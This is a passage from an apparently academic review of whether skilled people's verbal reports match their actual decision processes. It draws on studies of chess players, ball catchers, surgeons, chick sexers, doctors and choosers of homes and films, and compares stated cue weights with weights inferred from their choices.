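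When the familiar move was good, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it. All 16 kept looking at the corner of the board involved in that move until the end, and experts were no better than novices at looking away. The nine experts who chose the best move gradually looked elsewhere. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices rejected it, and their eyes gradually left the corner. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players can see a blunder fail and so start looking for a new idea, but get no such feedback from a move that works reasonably well. This distinction between good moves and blunders is plausible, but the evidence for it compares a single problem with three others that differed from it in more than the quality of the familiar move.

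After the last problem, Sheridan and Reingold also showed the players each position again, with the corner outlined, and asked what they had been thinking. These retrospective reports agreed fairly well with the eye movements. Most players said they had considered the familiar move first, and their eyes had reached the corner in an average of 0.4 seconds for experts and 0.7 seconds for novices. The experts who found the best move said they had ruled out the mate and then looked elsewhere. One said, "I didn't see the mate on a7, so I looked at the other side."

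Some of these experts also mentioned thinking about how the best move would help their pieces in the corner. Their comments helped explain why the successful experts looked back at the corner more and more often, but only briefly. A researcher who measured only the share of time spent looking there might have mistaken those looks for a failure to let go of the familiar move. Sheridan and Reingold concluded that the measure used in the 2008 study could exaggerate how stuck players are, and they recommended counting separate visits as well.

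The follow-up confirms that players who choose a familiar move keep looking at it. It couldn't test again for the mismatch between words and gaze, because the players didn't speak while they solved the problems and the interviewers didn't ask whether they had been searching for a better move. Several experts who chose the familiar move said they were unsure it was the best.

In another experiment from *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić and colleagues gave 12 specialists in a particular opening three similar positions. In the first, a well-known plan works. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square and the plan fails, as all 12 recognised. In the third, the bishop is still on that square, but other changes make the plan work again. Only four players, all grandmasters, chose it. Most of the others had mentioned the plan aloud but rejected it because they wrongly judged the result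 to be bad, whereas the candidate masters on the two-mate board had never seen the short mate. Eye movements probably could not have revealed that the specialists had considered the plan and misjudged it. The researchers attribute the misjudgment to the bishop, an interpretation based on how they had built the problems.

A master's running commentary therefore seems most useful as human data when she names particular moves and evaluates them. A researcher can check such remarks against the board and the move she chose. A general remark such as "I considered the alternatives" is weak evidence of which features of the position she took into account, even if she makes it sincerely while still looking at the board.

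### Judgments made in five seconds

Players make some judgments so quickly that they have very little time to comment. When Chassy and colleagues had players rate positions after a five-second look, the average error was 1.58 points among candidate masters and 1.17 among world-class players. Players usually answered within two or three seconds of the position disappearing, and stronger players took no longer than weaker ones.

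Someone who called every position equal would have an average error of about 1.71, because the researchers chose equal numbers of positions for each of the seven points on the scale. The candidate masters did only slightly better. Five seconds was enough for stronger players to judge positions more accurately than weaker ones, but even the world's best were off by more than a point on average.

Chassy and colleagues considered the objection that players had time to judge the positions by explicit criteria. Chess manuals recommend comparing the two sides on king safety, material, piece activity, pawn structure, space, control of the centre and initiative. The researchers replied that just counting up to 24 pieces takes more than five seconds at a normal speaking rate of four syllables per second. They added that the manuals rarely explain how to combine the criteria, such as whether extra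 space makes up for a weak king, and that highly skilled players very rarely evaluate positions this way.

Their reply rules out only the idea that players recite a checklist to themselves. A master can see that a king is exposed without forming the words, just as a driver can see that a light is red. King safety could therefore be a cue that players use during those five seconds and could truthfully name if asked. The researchers did not test this by comparing the players' ratings with each position's king safety, material and other features. The experiment shows that skilled judgment doesn't need verbal analysis, but it leaves open whether the features masters talk about are the ones they see.

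Verbal analysis may still be useful. Chassy and colleagues cite an experiment by Moxley and others in which players had five minutes per position, and on complex positions players at all levels tended to improve on the first move they had thought of. Chassy and colleagues also argue that recognition and calculation alternate the whole time a player is thinking, rather than reasoning taking over only if intuition fails. If so, a think-aloud transcript has a gap each time a new move occurs to the player, not only in its opening seconds.

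### Whether speaking changes the thinking

Researchers can use a concurrent report only if the person would have thought in much the same way in silence. Ericsson and Simon predicted that simply voicing thoughts would leave thinking much the same, but that having to explain them would change it. Some experiments, including one by Russo and colleagues in 1989, suggested that simply thinking aloud can also alter how people solve a task. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) analysed 94 studies together in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* and found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes what they do. This finding does not cover interviews in which an expert has to justify each choice. It also concerns performance, and people who perform just as well while talking may still leave out most of what they are thinking.

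Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They recruited 700 people online to play the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24 (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4). They asked 640 people to think aloud and gave the other 60 no such instruction. Everyone had ten problems and up to three minutes for each. A program monitored speech and reminded people who fell silent to keep talking.

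People who thought aloud solved 49 percent of the problems, and the comparison group solved 53 percent of the same problems. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067), so the experiment doesn't rule out that speaking makes people slightly worse. It did make them slower, averaging 125.1 seconds compared with 117.7. The same problems tended to be hard for both groups. Success rates on each problem correlated at 0.79 between the two groups, which is not significantly lower than the 0.83 between random subgroups of the people who thought aloud. If talking had pushed people into a different method, some problems should have become easier and others harder. The test isn't conclusive, since two methods can have trouble with the same problems, but it is better evidence than an average score about whether talking changes the method.

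The transcripts also helped explain the results. People solved 20 percent of the problems that required division, compared with 59 percent of the others. Of those who failed a division problem, 47 percent had never tried dividing, as far as their transcripts show. Right and wrong answers alone could not have separated people who didn't think of division from people who divided badly.

However, Wurgaft and colleagues threw out 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task, despite the instructions and reminders. They used a language model to turn the remaining transcripts into diagrams of each person's search, and its coding matched human coders' somewhat less closely than theirs matched each other's. An apparent gap in someone's thinking may therefore partly reflect what they left unsaid or how the model coded what they said.

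### What spoken reasoning adds to a record of choices

Another way to test a concurrent report is to see whether it helps predict what the same person does next. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used data from 72 people who reasoned aloud before each of 19 choices between two gambles. For each person, a language model wrote small programs meant to reproduce the choices, tested them and tried to improve on the best one so far. In one condition it was given only the person's choices, and in the other it was also given the spoken reasoning. The researchers scored the programs on ten choices kept out of the language model's instructions. They repeated the process ten times for each person and compared the best program from each condition.

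The spoken reasoning improved the score for 43 of the 72 people (59.7 percent), and the average improvement was statistically significant. One family of programs compared the values of the two gambles directly, a second first combined each gamble's gains, losses and odds into a single score, and a third followed if-then rules. For 69.4 percent of the people, the best program came from a different family when the language model had their words. Of the people whose choices alone had suggested direct comparison, 57 percent were best described by the second family once their words were included.

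This addresses a problem with relying on behaviour alone, since quite different processes can lead to the same choices. Nineteen choices do little to tell those processes apart, and a person's words may be evidence for one of them. But Xie and colleagues don't report how often the best program's family would change if they repeated all the runs on the same choices. If it changed for half the people, 69.4 percent would be much less impressive. The families also overlap, because a program that compares two gambles directly must still work out what each is worth.

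A report that improves predictions of a player's choices may reflect what she prefers without accurately describing how she decides. Suppose a player says, "I never risk a loss if I can avoid it," because she likes to think of herself as careful. If she does tend to avoid losses, her remark will help a program predict her choices, even if she makes each one on a quick feeling and finds the reason afterwards.

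Neither Wurgaft and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested experts. Their participants were mostly working through arithmetic or gambles for the first time, step by step, which is when Ericsson and Simon expect reports to be fullest. A chess master recognises much of what matters in a position, so her words might add less to a record of her moves. Researchers could test this by repeating Xie and colleagues' experiment with masters and, for comparison, giving the language model a different master's commentary on the same positions. If that commentary improved the predictions just as much, the master's own report would have contributed only what any well-taught player might have said.

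## Skilled people who describe their own skill wrongly or in part

Nobody knows for certain which features of a position influence a chess master, so researchers can check her explanations only indirectly. Catching a ball is a better test of whether people describe their own skill accurately. Psychologists have filmed people running to catch balls, worked out which visual information controls the running, and compared it with what catchers say they do.

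### How people run to a catch

McLeod and Dienes (1996) filmed six skilled catchers, one of them a professional footballer, for *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each man. Every ball came straight towards him but could land several metres in front of or behind him, so he only had to decide whether to run forwards or backwards, and how fast.

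The cue in use is the angle of gaze, which is how far above the horizontal the catcher is looking as he follows the ball. If he stands still, the angle changes in one of three ways:

- If the ball is going to land in front of him, the angle rises and then falls.
- If the ball is going over his head, the angle rises faster and faster until he is looking straight up.
- If the ball is going to hit him in the eye, the angle keeps rising until the ball arrives, but more and more slowly.

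A catcher's gaze keeps rising even while the ball is coming down. Suppose there is no air resistance, and the ball starts at his eye level and takes T seconds to reach him at a constant horizontal speed u. After t seconds, its horizontal distance from him is u(T − t) and its height above his eye is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The tangent of his angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance, or gt/(2u), so it grows at a constant rate. The angle itself therefore keeps rising, but ever more slowly, and never reaches 90 degrees. Seville Chapman published this result in 1968.

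A running catcher can use the same pattern to control his speed. He watches the ball for about half a second, then sets off. If he is running forwards and the tangent starts to grow more slowly, the ball will drop in front of him, so he speeds up. If it starts to grow faster, the ball will go over his head, so he slows down. When he is running backwards, he does the opposite. The ball can get past him only if the angle falls to zero or reaches 90 degrees, which can't happen while the tangent grows steadily. The method also works for real flights, although air resistance can shorten a well-hit baseball's flight by up to 40 percent.

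A catcher who runs this way doesn't need to know where the ball will land. In the films, the men were still moving when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. McLeod and Dienes also fired some balls higher, which took about four seconds to come down instead of three. The catcher had time to reach the spot early and wait, but he ran more slowly and arrived when the ball did. McLeod and Dienes left open how the nervous system does this, and catchers may not compute tangents at all.

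### What catchers say

In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games how they would know whether to move forwards or backwards for a catch. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze. He worked it out on the spot, got the details wrong and said he had never thought of it before. Some of the others credited "experience" but could not say what they had learned from it.

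The rest said they used the highest point of the ball's flight. If it was halfway between them and the thrower, they were in the right place. If it was nearer the thrower, they would run forwards, and if nearer to them, they would run back. This method would not work. Catchers start running in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point, and they cannot tell when it gets there because their gaze rises smoothly through that moment. Air resistance also makes the flight lopsided, so the highest point is a poor guide to where the ball will land.

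In the second experiment, the researchers asked more specific questions, as Newell and Shanks's criticism requires. They explained the angle of gaze to 24 students, using a rising rocket and a descending parachutist as examples, and asked how the angle would change as the students watched five kinds of throw. Judges gave high scores, averaging up to 98 percent, to the answers about balls that would fall short, go over the student's head, or be caught low or high. For a ball caught in front of the eyes, the score was 28 percent. Most students wrongly said that their gaze would go up and then down. They were as confident about this as about their correct answers, and people who played ball games at a high level did no better than the others.

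Reed and colleagues suspect that the correct answers came from the same faulty theory. People seem to imagine the flight from the side and assume that their gaze rises and falls with the ball. This is true when the ball lands short, but not when they can catch it at eye level, and the eye-level case produces the pattern that catchers rely on when they run. By Nisbett and Wilson's test, the correct answers are not evidence of self-knowledge, because someone who had never caught a ball could have given most of them.

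In the third experiment, nine students imagined the throws and then tried to catch real balls, and after each task they chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze might change. The researchers told them to attend to their gaze and filmed the catches. The average score for balls caught in front of the face was 44 percent before the students tried catching and 53 percent afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the catch closest to eye level, every student's gaze had risen throughout. One student chose the right description, six said their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

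The six were nearly right, because the angle rises only slowly near the end of a flight of about a second. Reed and colleagues reply that catchers in an earlier experiment used such changes to control their running, at even steeper angles. But that shows only that people's running responds to the change. They may still be unable to notice it, even when they attend to it. The second experiment is better evidence of a false belief, because people in it confidently described a gaze that would have made them miss the ball.

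Reed and colleagues argue against the possibility that catchers use some other cue, which they could have reported if asked. They say the gaze-angle theory is the only one available for balls coming straight at the catcher, and that it explains 99 percent of the variation in the data. They add that any other cue would have to rise and fall with the angle of gaze, so a catcher conscious of it could easily work out how the angle changes. That last step is less secure, since people often fail to draw easy conclusions from what they know. Still, none of the cues that participants named could have got them to the ball.

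McLeod and Maass also built a small neural network that took the changing angle of gaze as input and produced forward or backward acceleration. They kept and recombined the versions that got closest to the ball, and after about 50 rounds the network ran for the ball the way people do. If researchers took catchers' stated concepts as their alignment target, they would search this network for a representation of the top of the ball's flight. Failing to find one would not be evidence that the network catches differently from people.

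### What surgeons leave out

The catchers who named the top of the flight described their skill wrongly, but surgeons who teach an operation are more likely to describe theirs incompletely. To find out what surgeons leave out, researchers compare their teaching with a longer list drawn up using cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for identifying the mental skills a job requires. Militello (2026), who led the development of one such method, describes a version in which the expert recalls a difficult incident and goes through it with an interviewer for up to two hours. The interviewer asks what the expert noticed, how she interpreted it and what she did. In another version, the expert works through a simulated case, and the interviewer then questions her about each judgment and asks where a less experienced person would go wrong.

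In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons, all known in their department as outstanding teachers, while each performed a colonoscopy in front of a junior doctor. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards the researchers interviewed the surgeons, compiled one list of 26 steps and another of decisions, and checked how many of each the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

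| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

A step counted as explained if the surgeon described how to do it as well as what to do.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar comparison for cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it, then interviewed them and three other surgeons to build a list of 46 items. On average, the teachers left out 71 percent of the items of clinical knowledge, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13 percent of the actions. *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation* (Morozova, Martindale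 and Currie, 2017) cites a 2012 finding by Clark and colleagues that surgeons describing a procedure from memory omitted almost 70 percent of what a novice needs.

The items on Sullivan and colleagues' list came from interviews with the same three surgeons who left some of them out, so the surgeons could name the steps when someone asked about them. This is a reason to doubt Sullivan and colleagues' claim that experts have "literally lost access" to the steps and decisions that practice has made automatic. Much of what the surgeons omitted therefore looks like what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, which stays unspoken until somebody needs it. For example, the list includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon with a sedated patient in front of her may see no reason to mention.

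The interviews didn't recover everything from each surgeon. In the cricothyrotomy study, surgeons described 44 percent of the items without prompting and 66 percent with it, so the other third of the list came from their colleagues. A surgeon may have left out an item because she does it without thinking or because she doesn't do it at all. Comparing the list with what she did while operating would help show which. Sullivan and colleagues had films of the colonoscopies, but they scored only what the surgeons had said.

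The percentages also depend on treating the longer list as complete. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) describe building what they call a "gold standard" for cricothyrotomy. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately, had each correct a written version, merged the six versions and sent the result round again. This can catch one person's lapses, but it will still miss a cue that none of the six can put into words. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they found no independent standard for colonoscopy, relied on three surgeons from their own institution, and had a single analyst do the interviewing and coding.

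Interviews about difficult cases can also miss skill at preventing complications. Morozova and colleagues interviewed four liver-transplant surgeons at one hospital, who sometimes struggled to think of examples. The surgeons explained that they didn't remember cases in which their expertise had prevented a complication. Militello reports that people retold incidents in the same way three and five months after a first interview. This consistency doesn't show that their accounts were accurate, since someone who believes a false theory of catching could repeat it just as consistently.

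There is better evidence that the lists contain useful information. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that surgical trainees performed procedures better after training based on such interviews than after conventional training. The two studies that measured technical performance only in medical students found no benefit. Where the training works, the items are useful for teaching, whether or not experienced surgeons rely on them.

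### What a chick sexer sees

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, long before the birds look different to most people. Professional chick sexers do this by opening the vent under the tail and looking inside. They can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 percent accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that they often claim that they have no idea how they decide and that they simply see whether a chick is male or female. He compares them to chess players who just see the next move.

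Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the important part of each picture in a published set of 18, which Biederman had been trying on and off for almost two decades to sort by sex. Carlson circled the bead, a swelling about the size of a pinhead. When the researchers compared the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched the difference for Carlson, and he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

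They then tested the rule on people who knew nothing about chicks. Before instruction, these people classified 60.5 percent of the pictures correctly, when guessing would give 50 percent. After they spent about a minute reading a one-page sheet that told them where to look and what shapes to look for, their accuracy rose to 84 percent. A comparison group that took the test twice without the sheet got slightly worse. Five professional sexers scored 72 percent on the same pictures.

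The beginners had not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles meant to show rare and difficult types, and in one photograph a female bead looked so much like a bulge that all five professionals called it male. With a live chick, a sexer can also press on the bead to see its shape better, though handling the bird is a separate skill that nobody learns from a sheet of paper.

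A rule that sorts chicks correctly may still differ from the one sexers use. Biederman and Shiffrar therefore compared which pictures beginners and professionals got wrong. Before the beginners were taught the rule, their accuracy on each picture correlated 0.21 with the professionals'. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the two groups mostly had trouble with the same pictures. This is fairly good evidence that professionals use the shape of the bead, or something closely tied to it, as a cue. However, a picture with a badly lit bead might be hard for anyone, whatever rule they follow. A stricter test would alter the shape of the bead in a picture and check whether the professionals change their answers.

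The sexers said they looked at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of the two shapes during training. They also said they matched each chick to one of many types. One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers need the types mainly for rare chicks whose bead is hard to classify. If so, the sexers named the useful cue but gave too much weight to the types.

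### Why some cues are easier to recover

Catchers described their skill wrongly because they held a persuasive theory about something they had experienced countless times. Their cue was easy to put into words ("my gaze keeps going up"), and Reed and colleagues offered them a description very close to that. A catcher finds out at once whether he has caught the ball, but his theory doesn't control his running, so errors in it never make him miss. Chick sexers also got good feedback on their accuracy, and one hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake. That feedback would have taught them to sort chicks well without teaching them to explain how.

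Better questioning helped in all of these studies, though not equally. When prompted, the surgeons described much of what they had left out. Accuracy was 28 percent among catchers who described an imagined catch and 53 percent among a different group who picked a description just after a real one. Biederman and Shiffrar asked Carlson to point, then looked for the pattern themselves instead of relying on him to explain it.

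Whether a skill involves movement or perception explains only part of how well people can describe it. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts poor reports of a runner's continuous adjustments, because these leave few intermediate results in short-term memory. The surgeons were indeed worse at explaining how to perform a step than at naming it. But they also left out more than half of the decisions, which are no more physical than a chess player's choice of a move.

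A good interviewer can probably draw plenty of knowledge out of medical experts. Militello cites interviews that revealed parts of nurses' expertise missing from existing training materials, and a separate group of nurses judged the findings accurate. But colleagues who have learned the same theories may approve a plausible mistake, just as most people who can catch a ball would probably accept the theory about the top of its flight.

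Chess masters have more practice than catchers at explaining themselves, but they too could hold a theory that works in most cases but not all. The catchers' theory fitted most of the throws but failed on the ball caught at eye level, so researchers who had asked only about the other throws would have concluded that people understood how they catch. Similarly, positions where an outpost coincides with several other advantages would not test a master's theory about outposts. Researchers could also borrow Biederman and Shiffrar's method by having masters mark the squares that matter, looking for a common pattern, and teaching it to weaker players. If those players then misjudged the same positions as the masters, that would be better evidence that the two groups judge positions the same way than if both got the easy positions right.

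## Stated cue weights compared with weights inferred from choices

Psychologists who study judgment invent cases in which the cues vary independently, so that they can separate the effect of each cue. They show a person a hundred or more cases, fit a formula to the answers to infer how much weight the person gave each cue, and then ask the person to state the weights.

The formula is usually a weighted sum. *Determinants of linear judgment*, which credits several papers from 1964 with showing how to fit it, describes a person's judgment Y of a case as

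Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

where each X is the value of a cue, each b is the weight the person gives that cue, and e is whatever the cues leave unexplained. A statistical program finds the weights that bring the sum as close as possible to the person's actual judgments.

### Two sets of weights that agree and still differ

Suppose a doctor looks at pairs of patients and chooses the one in each pair who needs a drug more. She has three cues: cholesterol, blood pressure and family history. She says they count for 50, 30 and 20 percent of her decision, but the weights that best fit her choices are 80, 15 and 5 percent.

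Her stated weights differ from the weights inferred from her choices by 30 points for cholesterol and 15 for each of the other cues, an average of 20. She still scores very well on the most common measure of self-knowledge, the correlation between the two sets of weights, which is about 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The correlation is high because the cues come in the same order in both sets, with cholesterol well ahead, and correlation does not depend on how large the weights are.

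The stated and fitted weights lead to the same choice if one patient is worse on all three cues, but they can disagree when the cues conflict. For example, if one patient has higher cholesterol, the other has higher blood pressure and a worse family history, and all the differences are equally large, the patients tie 50 to 50 on the stated weights, but the first scores higher on the fitted weights, 80 to 20.

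If the cues vary independently, cholesterol points the opposite way from both other cues in about a quarter of all pairs. Scores calculated from the two sets of weights would still correlate at about 0.91 across patients. Someone who trained an AI model to apply the doctor's stated weights might therefore think it matched her well until they looked at those pairs separately.

### What doctors say they take into account

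Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early comparisons in 1971 and reached mostly negative conclusions about how well people know their own weights. *A note on determining the number of cues used* (Beckstead, 2007) describes poor self-knowledge as the widely accepted finding. It reports a second robust finding, that people say they use more cues than their fitted weights show.

A study of family doctors illustrates both. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, asked 35 general practitioners around Plymouth, England, how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 invented patients. A computer displayed 13 cues for each patient, in randomly generated combinations. Afterwards the doctors said which way each cue had influenced their decisions and rated how much it had done so from 0 to 10. The table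 gives the results for six of the cues.

| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions showed this (of 33) | Median stated rating | Mean fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
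| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |

Nearly all the doctors said that family history mattered, but it detectably raised the likelihood of a prescription for only seven of them. The patient's attitude to treatment, which is not a risk factor for heart disease, had a slightly larger average effect than diabetes. Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a cue, but less reliable when they said they had used one.

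Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew that these risk factors were medically relevant but could not weigh so many at once. If so, the stated weights reflect what the doctors had learned about heart disease more accurately than how they used that knowledge. This would support Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their judgments by what ought to have influenced them.

That theory doesn't easily explain what the doctors said about smoking. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, so a doctor reciting a textbook would say she was more likely to prescribe to smokers. Yet 19 doctors said they were less likely to, and the decisions of 11 of them showed this. Some saw a chance to make patients quit by withholding the drug, and others asked why they should help people who wouldn't help themselves. The media had already debated whether doctors should treat smokers, so these doctors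 may have been stating a position they had taken in that debate, though many of them also acted on it.

### Whether the unused cues were really unused

Evans and colleagues counted a cue as used only if its weight was statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance. Beckstead objects that a cue can fail this test simply because the person judged too few cases. He cites an experiment by Phelps and Shanteau in which seven livestock judges rated the breeding quality of pigs. The judges appeared to use 10.1 cues on average when they rated 128 descriptions, but only 0.9 when they made 16 judgments from photographs. When Beckstead recalculated the size of the effects, many of the cues were more strongly related to the judgments made from photographs than to those made from descriptions.

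The Plymouth doctors judged many more cases than that, but the test could still have missed weak cues. If the 13 cues together explained half of the variation in a doctor's answers, a single cue would need a weight of about 0.13 to count as significant. If a doctor gave family history the average weight of 0.06, the test would usually miss it, even though he was right to say it made some difference. So some of the doctors who seemed to imagine using a cue probably did use it a little.

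The doctors still seem to have exaggerated how much. They gave diabetes and family history the same median rating, although the average effect of diabetes was two and a half times as large. Even this comparison depends partly on the patients the researchers invented, all 130 of whom had high cholesterol, between 6.5 and 8.0 millimoles per litre. With a wider range, cholesterol would probably have had a larger fitted weight without any change in how the doctors thought.

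Stated weights can also look wrong because of how researchers measure importance. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two young stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies. Each company had a high or low value, or a rising or falling trend, on 11 factors that one of the brokers had chosen, such as dividend yield and profit margin. Afterwards each broker divided 100 points among the factors to show how much each factor had influenced him.

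Slovic measured a factor's importance by how far the average rating moved when the factor changed, and also by the share of the variation in ratings that the factor explained, which depends on the square of that movement. The points given by the broker who had chosen the factors were extremely close to the first measure, and the other broker's were less accurate. Both brokers' points were far from the second.

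Squaring shrinks the relative weights of minor cues. If a doctor truly gave three cues weights of 50, 30 and 20 and reported them accurately, the squared measure would put them at roughly 66, 24 and 11, and she would seem to have overstated the two smaller ones. Slovic preferred the unsquared measure, partly because experts should have some insight into their own weights, which is circular if the question is whether they have any. But the unsquared measure is also closer to what people normally mean when they say one cue counts twice as much as another.

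The broker who had chosen the factors had given an elaborate reason for including each one, but several had no significant effect on his ratings. This mistake doesn't depend on the choice of measure. He had recruited the second broker as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32. A single "expert" alignment target made by averaging the two men's weights might describe neither of them.

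A weighted sum also misses any cue whose meaning depends on another cue. The first broker liked a high dividend yield when a company's profit margin was falling, but preferred a low yield when the margin was rising. He explained that a large dividend makes up for poor prospects, whereas a healthy company that pays one is probably not investing enough in growth. A model that only adds up cues would average these opposite effects and could give yield a weight near zero. The broker would then seem to be wrong if he called yield important. (Slovic had shown him a graph of the pattern before asking about it, so his account of it could be a post hoc explanation.)

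### Weights that people learned or recognised

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by teaching people a rule with known weights. In *Subjective versus statistical importance weights* (John and Edwards, 1978), nine students guessed the prices of 100 diamonds from ratings of cut, colour, clarity and carat. After each guess, a computer showed the correct price, calculated with weights of 400 for carat, 200 for cut, 100 for clarity and 50 for colour, plus some random variation. Nobody told the students these weights. When asked how important each quality was, most gave weights that closely reproduced the true prices. For three of the nine, the stated weights did worse than weights fitted to the student's own guesses.

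John and Edwards concluded that the negative assessment from 1971 was out of date. They also used the result to argue against Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that clinicians and stockbrokers who state their weights correctly are only remembering what they were taught, since the students had no rules to remember. However, the students may have worked out some rules while learning, and people who had never seen the prices might also guess that large diamonds cost more.

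People may also know their weights better than they can express them in numbers. Beckstead describes two experiments in which Reilly and Doherty showed students several sets of fitted weights and asked them to pick out their own. Seven of 11 succeeded in the first experiment and 35 of 77 in the second. Some of the Plymouth doctors could also recognise their own weights about ten months after judging the patients. But Reilly and Doherty had set every non-significant weight to zero, and most of the students said they looked for the zeros. They may have remembered which cues they ignored without knowing how they had weighed the rest.

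### A larger test with homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that older studies probably misjudged people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone adds up weighted cues. People often take shortcuts. Someone choosing a home might decide by size alone, or treat every feature she cares about as equally important. She might also note which home is better on each feature but ignore by how much. Morris and colleagues tested for six methods, made up of the weighted sum, these three shortcuts and combinations of them. Only 40 percent of participants used the weighted sum.

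Their five studies included 1,144 people across the United States, after exclusions for reasons such as inattention. In three studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two options described by nine features. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would be asked about it later. Afterwards, participants stated their weights and said whether they had used each shortcut.

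| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Mean correlation without people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference between weights, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

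People would have named the whole method correctly about 17 percent of the time by guessing. About half of those choosing homes used a single feature, and they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The correlations remained high without these people, so their answers explain only a little of the result.

In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues ran a version of the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They paired 421 observers with people who had chosen homes or films, showed each observer all of the partner's choices, and asked how the partner had made them. The observers earned a bonus that rose with their accuracy, which the choosers had not been offered, but they were still less accurate. Their stated weights had a mean correlation of about 0.63 with the fitted weights for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. The choosers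 were also 24 to 35 percent more likely to name the right method.

These gaps are good evidence that the choosers knew something about their decisions that nobody could work out from the choices alone. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the more plausible explanation, though they grant that their data don't prove it. The knowledge could instead have come from experience, as when a person has learned that she hates small homes. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background.

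They also described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The scientists' average guess for the correlation was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, averaging 0.32. However, the scientists were right in predicting that 36 percent of people would name the method correctly.

People can do well on weights and badly on method partly because of how the researchers scored the weights. They asked people to rate each feature, list the features that mattered, and name the one that mattered most. They averaged the three answers, giving more influence to whichever suited the method suggested by the person's choices. Suppose someone chose by size alone but believed she had also considered the kitchen and the traffic. The researchers would rely mainly on her answer about the most important feature,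 so her weights would score close to 1, but she would get the question about the single-feature shortcut wrong. The Plymouth doctors made the same kind of mistake when they named cues that had little effect. Morris and colleagues report that other ways of combining the answers gave similar results, so the scoring doesn't explain away the high correlations. But people could still have overstated their minor cues despite a high correlation.

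Research on school choice is less favourable. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), 16.4 percent of parents' 2,828 choices would have been different if the parents had followed their stated weights instead of the weights inferred from their choices. Parents' importance ratings also had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the inferred weights. That correlation was calculated across parents for each feature, so it doesn't reflect whether parents know which features matter most to nearly everyone. Morris and colleagues compared the nine features within each person, so such common knowledge can raise the agreement they measured. The observers' scores indicate how much of the choosers' accuracy an outsider could have matched.

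### When nobody supplies the list

Everyone in Morris and colleagues' studies saw nine labeled features in a table and then answered questions about the same nine, so they never had to notice or name a feature themselves. The shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings missed the influence of position, which nobody had listed for them. Morris and colleagues put the homes and films in random order and didn't ask whether position had made a difference, so their results don't conflict with the stocking study. They also acknowledge that features may influence people less consciously when nobody spells them out.

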